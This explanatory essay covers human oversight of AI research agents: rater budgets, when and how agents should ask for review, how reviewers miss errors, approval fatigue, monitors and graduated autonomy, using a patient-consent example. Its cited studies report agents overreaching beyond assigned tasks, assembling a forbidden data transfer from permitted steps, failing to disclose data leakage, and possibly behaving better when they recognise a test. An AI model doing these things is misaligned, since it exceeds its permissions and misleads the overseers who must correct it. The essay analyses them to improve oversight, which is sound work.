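Developers can also choose who labels a case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, describes a way of selecting conversations and raters together to learn as much as possible from a limited budget. Developers could use it to send privacy questions to former patients, whose answers are hard to predict from doctors' answers. But a system that treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability would stop asking the patients.

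### More cases or more raters?

Developers can use a fixed number of ratings to cover many cases with one rater each, or fewer cases with several raters each. Suppose the question has a right answer, such as whether a data file still contains patients' postcodes, and each rater is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five raters is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%.

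Now suppose the question is whether the hospital should use the records without asking, and 60% of people think it should. A majority of five raters will still take that view about 68% of the time, but this figure no longer measures accuracy, because the ratings only estimate how opinion is split. With five raters, the margin of error is about 43 percentage points. A hundred raters reduce it to about 10 points, but can't establish which side is right.

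*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) shows a similar contrast in simulations of people labelling images. Adding raters improved agreement quickly at first, but the gains levelled off after about six to eight raters. When the raters belonged to two sizeable groups with different labelling conventions, agreement stayed noticeably lower even when more were added.

For training, labelling more cases usually seems better than collecting more labels on each one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much extra labels improve predictions of a panel's ratings in three datasets about emotion in conversation. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In simulations with 15 budgets, spreading labels across items always beat concentrating them on a few, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Rating emotions is very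 different from judging research ethics, though, and the paper warns against treating the result as a universal rule.

Tests that compare models can need many more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item for reliable results rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

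Developers could combine both approaches, for example by collecting one rating on each of 2,000 short cases and 100 ratings on each of 20 contested ones. At $5.55 for a three-minute expert judgement, the 4,000 ratings would cost $22,200, the same as 25 full reviews of an agent's run. The contested cases would show where opinion is divided, and developers could include patients among the 100 raters.

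### When should an agent ask?

While working, an agent should ask a person for a review when the expected loss avoided outweighs the person's time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its plan contains an error that would waste 200 hours, and a review catches 80% of such errors. Asking saves 0.05 × 200 × 0.8 = 8 hours on average, so a 2-hour review is worthwhile. If the chance of error is only 1%, asking saves 1.6 hours on average, so the review isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is a 1.25% chance of error.

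In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model apply a more general version of this rule. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and calculates the expected value of its best action. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers and calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing one. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

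For example, an agent might be 70% sure which of two analyses a scientist wants. If the right one is worth 10 hours and the wrong one nothing, acting immediately is worth 7 hours on average. A question that settles which one the scientist wants raises this to 10, so it is worth asking if it takes less than 3 hours. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

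The method needs someone to specify what each outcome is worth. Dong and colleagues made a correct diagnosis worth 10 points and a correctly guessed animal worth 1, which few people would dispute. But in the dementia study, the hospital's researchers might consider unauthorised use of the records as bad as losing 20 hours, while patients might consider it as bad as losing 2,000. With a 5% chance of error and the same 80% catch rate, asking saves 0.8 hours by the researchers' estimate and 80 by the patients', so a 2-hour review is worthwhile only by the patients' estimate.

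Better predictions can't resolve this, because the two groups disagree about the size of the loss. They may even disagree about whether using the records is an error. An agent that considers only its user's losses will therefore ask too rarely.

Developers could leave technical choices to the calculation and set fixed rules for contested ones. For instance, they could require an agent to ask before it uses patient records for any new purpose. People would still have to agree on the rule, but they could do so once, with patients involved. A fixed rule also helps when an agent overlooks the consent problem, because without the rule the agent would put the chance of error at zero and never ask.

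### When during the run?

Errors accumulate over a long run. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) schedule checks to minimise the expected total time, which includes both the checks themselves and the time needed to find an error later, correct it and redo the work that followed.

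They compared this schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks. The scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the method assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, some participants missed errors in hotel bookings partly because it was unclear what counted as an error. Booking a hotel that costs slightly more but has better transport links isn't obviously a mistake, and ethical choices can be much less clear.

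The best time to ask also depends on what the agent doesn't know. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 task variants and supplied it at different points in the run. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on one benchmark, in which agents used software tools and took 6 to 20 actions per run.

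| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An explanation of the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the run. On code repair, though, an explanation 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Gulati and colleagues' full results therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. On a benchmark of office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, partly because agents usually failed even with full instructions.

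Left to themselves, the models rarely asked at the best time. In 100 sessions each on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask at better times.

A rule about consent is a constraint on how the agent may work. In the code-repair tests, learning of a missing constraint near the end still raised success from 56% to 68%, but those tests measured only whether the agent finished the task correctly. If the agent has already opened the patients' records, learning about the consent form can improve its report but can't undo the access, so it needs to ask before it loads the data.

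### Showing reviewers the consequences

Asking a human for approval helps only if the reviewer can spot the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

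Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
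| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display put the user's restriction at the top and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of reorganising the log is uncertain. The adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

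The value of asking for a review depends on how many unsafe requests reviewers catch. With the short description, they caught 45%, so a review in the earlier example would save 4.5 hours instead of 8. With the best display, they caught 76%, so it would save 7.6 hours. The additional 3.1 hours saved far outweigh the extra 17 seconds of a reviewer's time, although real research logs would take much longer to read.

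Better displays don't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the last, 12 people used a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the process behind it looked reasonable. In the same way, a reviewer could miss a consent problem in a dementia analysis because the analysis looks careful.

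People can also work hard at the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants who ran tests and inspected an agent's code but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, a reviewer could rerun the whole dementia analysis and learn nothing about what the patients agreed to.

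Software could point reviewers to the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, organise an agent's log into linked actions and evidence, then have a model look for choices that a person should verify. They connected this system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one task, the system found that validation data had entered the training set and produced an apparent gain. In another, it detected that the plan didn't specify whether to prioritise accuracy or recall, and asked the user. Codex disclosed neither problem when it ran without the system.

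But even the best model pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of 100 coding sessions with real users. Without the new method, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest sessions and 42% on the longest. The team didn't measure whether the method helped human reviewers make better decisions.

### Fewer approval requests

Asking people for approval too often can make their approval meaningless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to excessive and uninformative requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Training on these approvals could therefore teach an agent that its users don't mind what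 it does.

In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) tested a data-analysis agent with 13 people at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility in Germany. In early sessions, the agent made many approval requests, even for harmless actions such as reading files. The team recommends asking only about sensitive actions, which at XFEL meant editing and running code. In the dementia study, however, reading is the sensitive action, because harm may begin when the agent opens the records.

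Sending reviewers fewer requests can help them catch more errors if it keeps them attentive. Suppose 200 requests contain five serious errors, four of them in the 20 most sensitive requests. Reviewers who see all 200 might become careless and catch 45% of the errors, or 2.25 on average. If they see only the 20 sensitive requests and catch 80% of the four errors there, they catch 3.2 on average.

There is little evidence yet that reviewers become more careful when they see fewer requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. When a model screened the actions first and referred ten of them to participants,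 including all seven that overreached, participants allowed 46% of those seven.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which meant many had postponed the decision. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, mostly because participants approved them when asked.

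Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, most people allowed one supposed overreach, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Participants who approved every action spent only about two and a half minutes on their decisions, so the study can't show how attention changes over months of real work.

### Committees and graduated autonomy

Tang and colleagues propose that a committee of human experts approve each query to a critical tool that could raise safety concerns. They also want experts to validate actions that the agent has too little data to support, and institutional boards trained in AI safety to provide oversight. They concede that more thorough checks slow an agent down, so they suggest using templates approved in advance for urgent decisions and slower review for decisions with long-term consequences.

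Having a committee approve every critical query would still be expensive. If five experts paid $111 an hour each spend ten minutes on a query, that query costs $92.50. Twenty such queries cost $1,850, about twice as much as one expert's full review after the run. If the committee takes a day to answer each query and the agent has to wait, a 12-hour run with 20 queries takes nearly three weeks. Committee members may also tire of similar requests, and a different committee might well decide differently.

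Judging queries one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them, such as matching hospital records with a public register. The committee would often do better to approve a plan that specifies which records the agent may open, what it may match them with and what it may share. Software could then block anything outside the plan and send proposed changes to the committee. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor that blocked suspicious actions cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

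Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with well-defined, low-risk tasks and gains freedom as it meets safety targets. This is a sensible way to catch common errors but a slow way to catch rare ones. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases, developers need about 300 cases without a failure. If ethical questions arise in 2% of runs, developers would need about 15,000 runs to see 300 cases that raise them. Written test cases would be quicker, but an agent might behave better when it recognises a test.

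A safety target needs an accepted standard of success, which contested cases lack. Success with low-risk work also may not carry over to high-risk work. For example, completing 300 weather studies without a fault is very little evidence of how an agent would treat patients.

Giving agents more autonomy can also erode the skills of the people who are supposed to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight matters most in rare cases that demand skill, and that automation leaves people least prepared for those cases. Reviewers who see one consent problem a year may not recognise it. A hospital could give them regular practice on simulated requests, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors they catch.

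Tang and colleagues report no trial of the committees or graduated autonomy. The studies of approval requests mostly involved everyday or software tasks, and none tested whether reviewers notice a contested ethical choice in a research agent's work. A hospital has good reason to require approval before an agent opens patient records, but until someone runs such a test, it shouldn't assume the reviewer will catch most mistakes.
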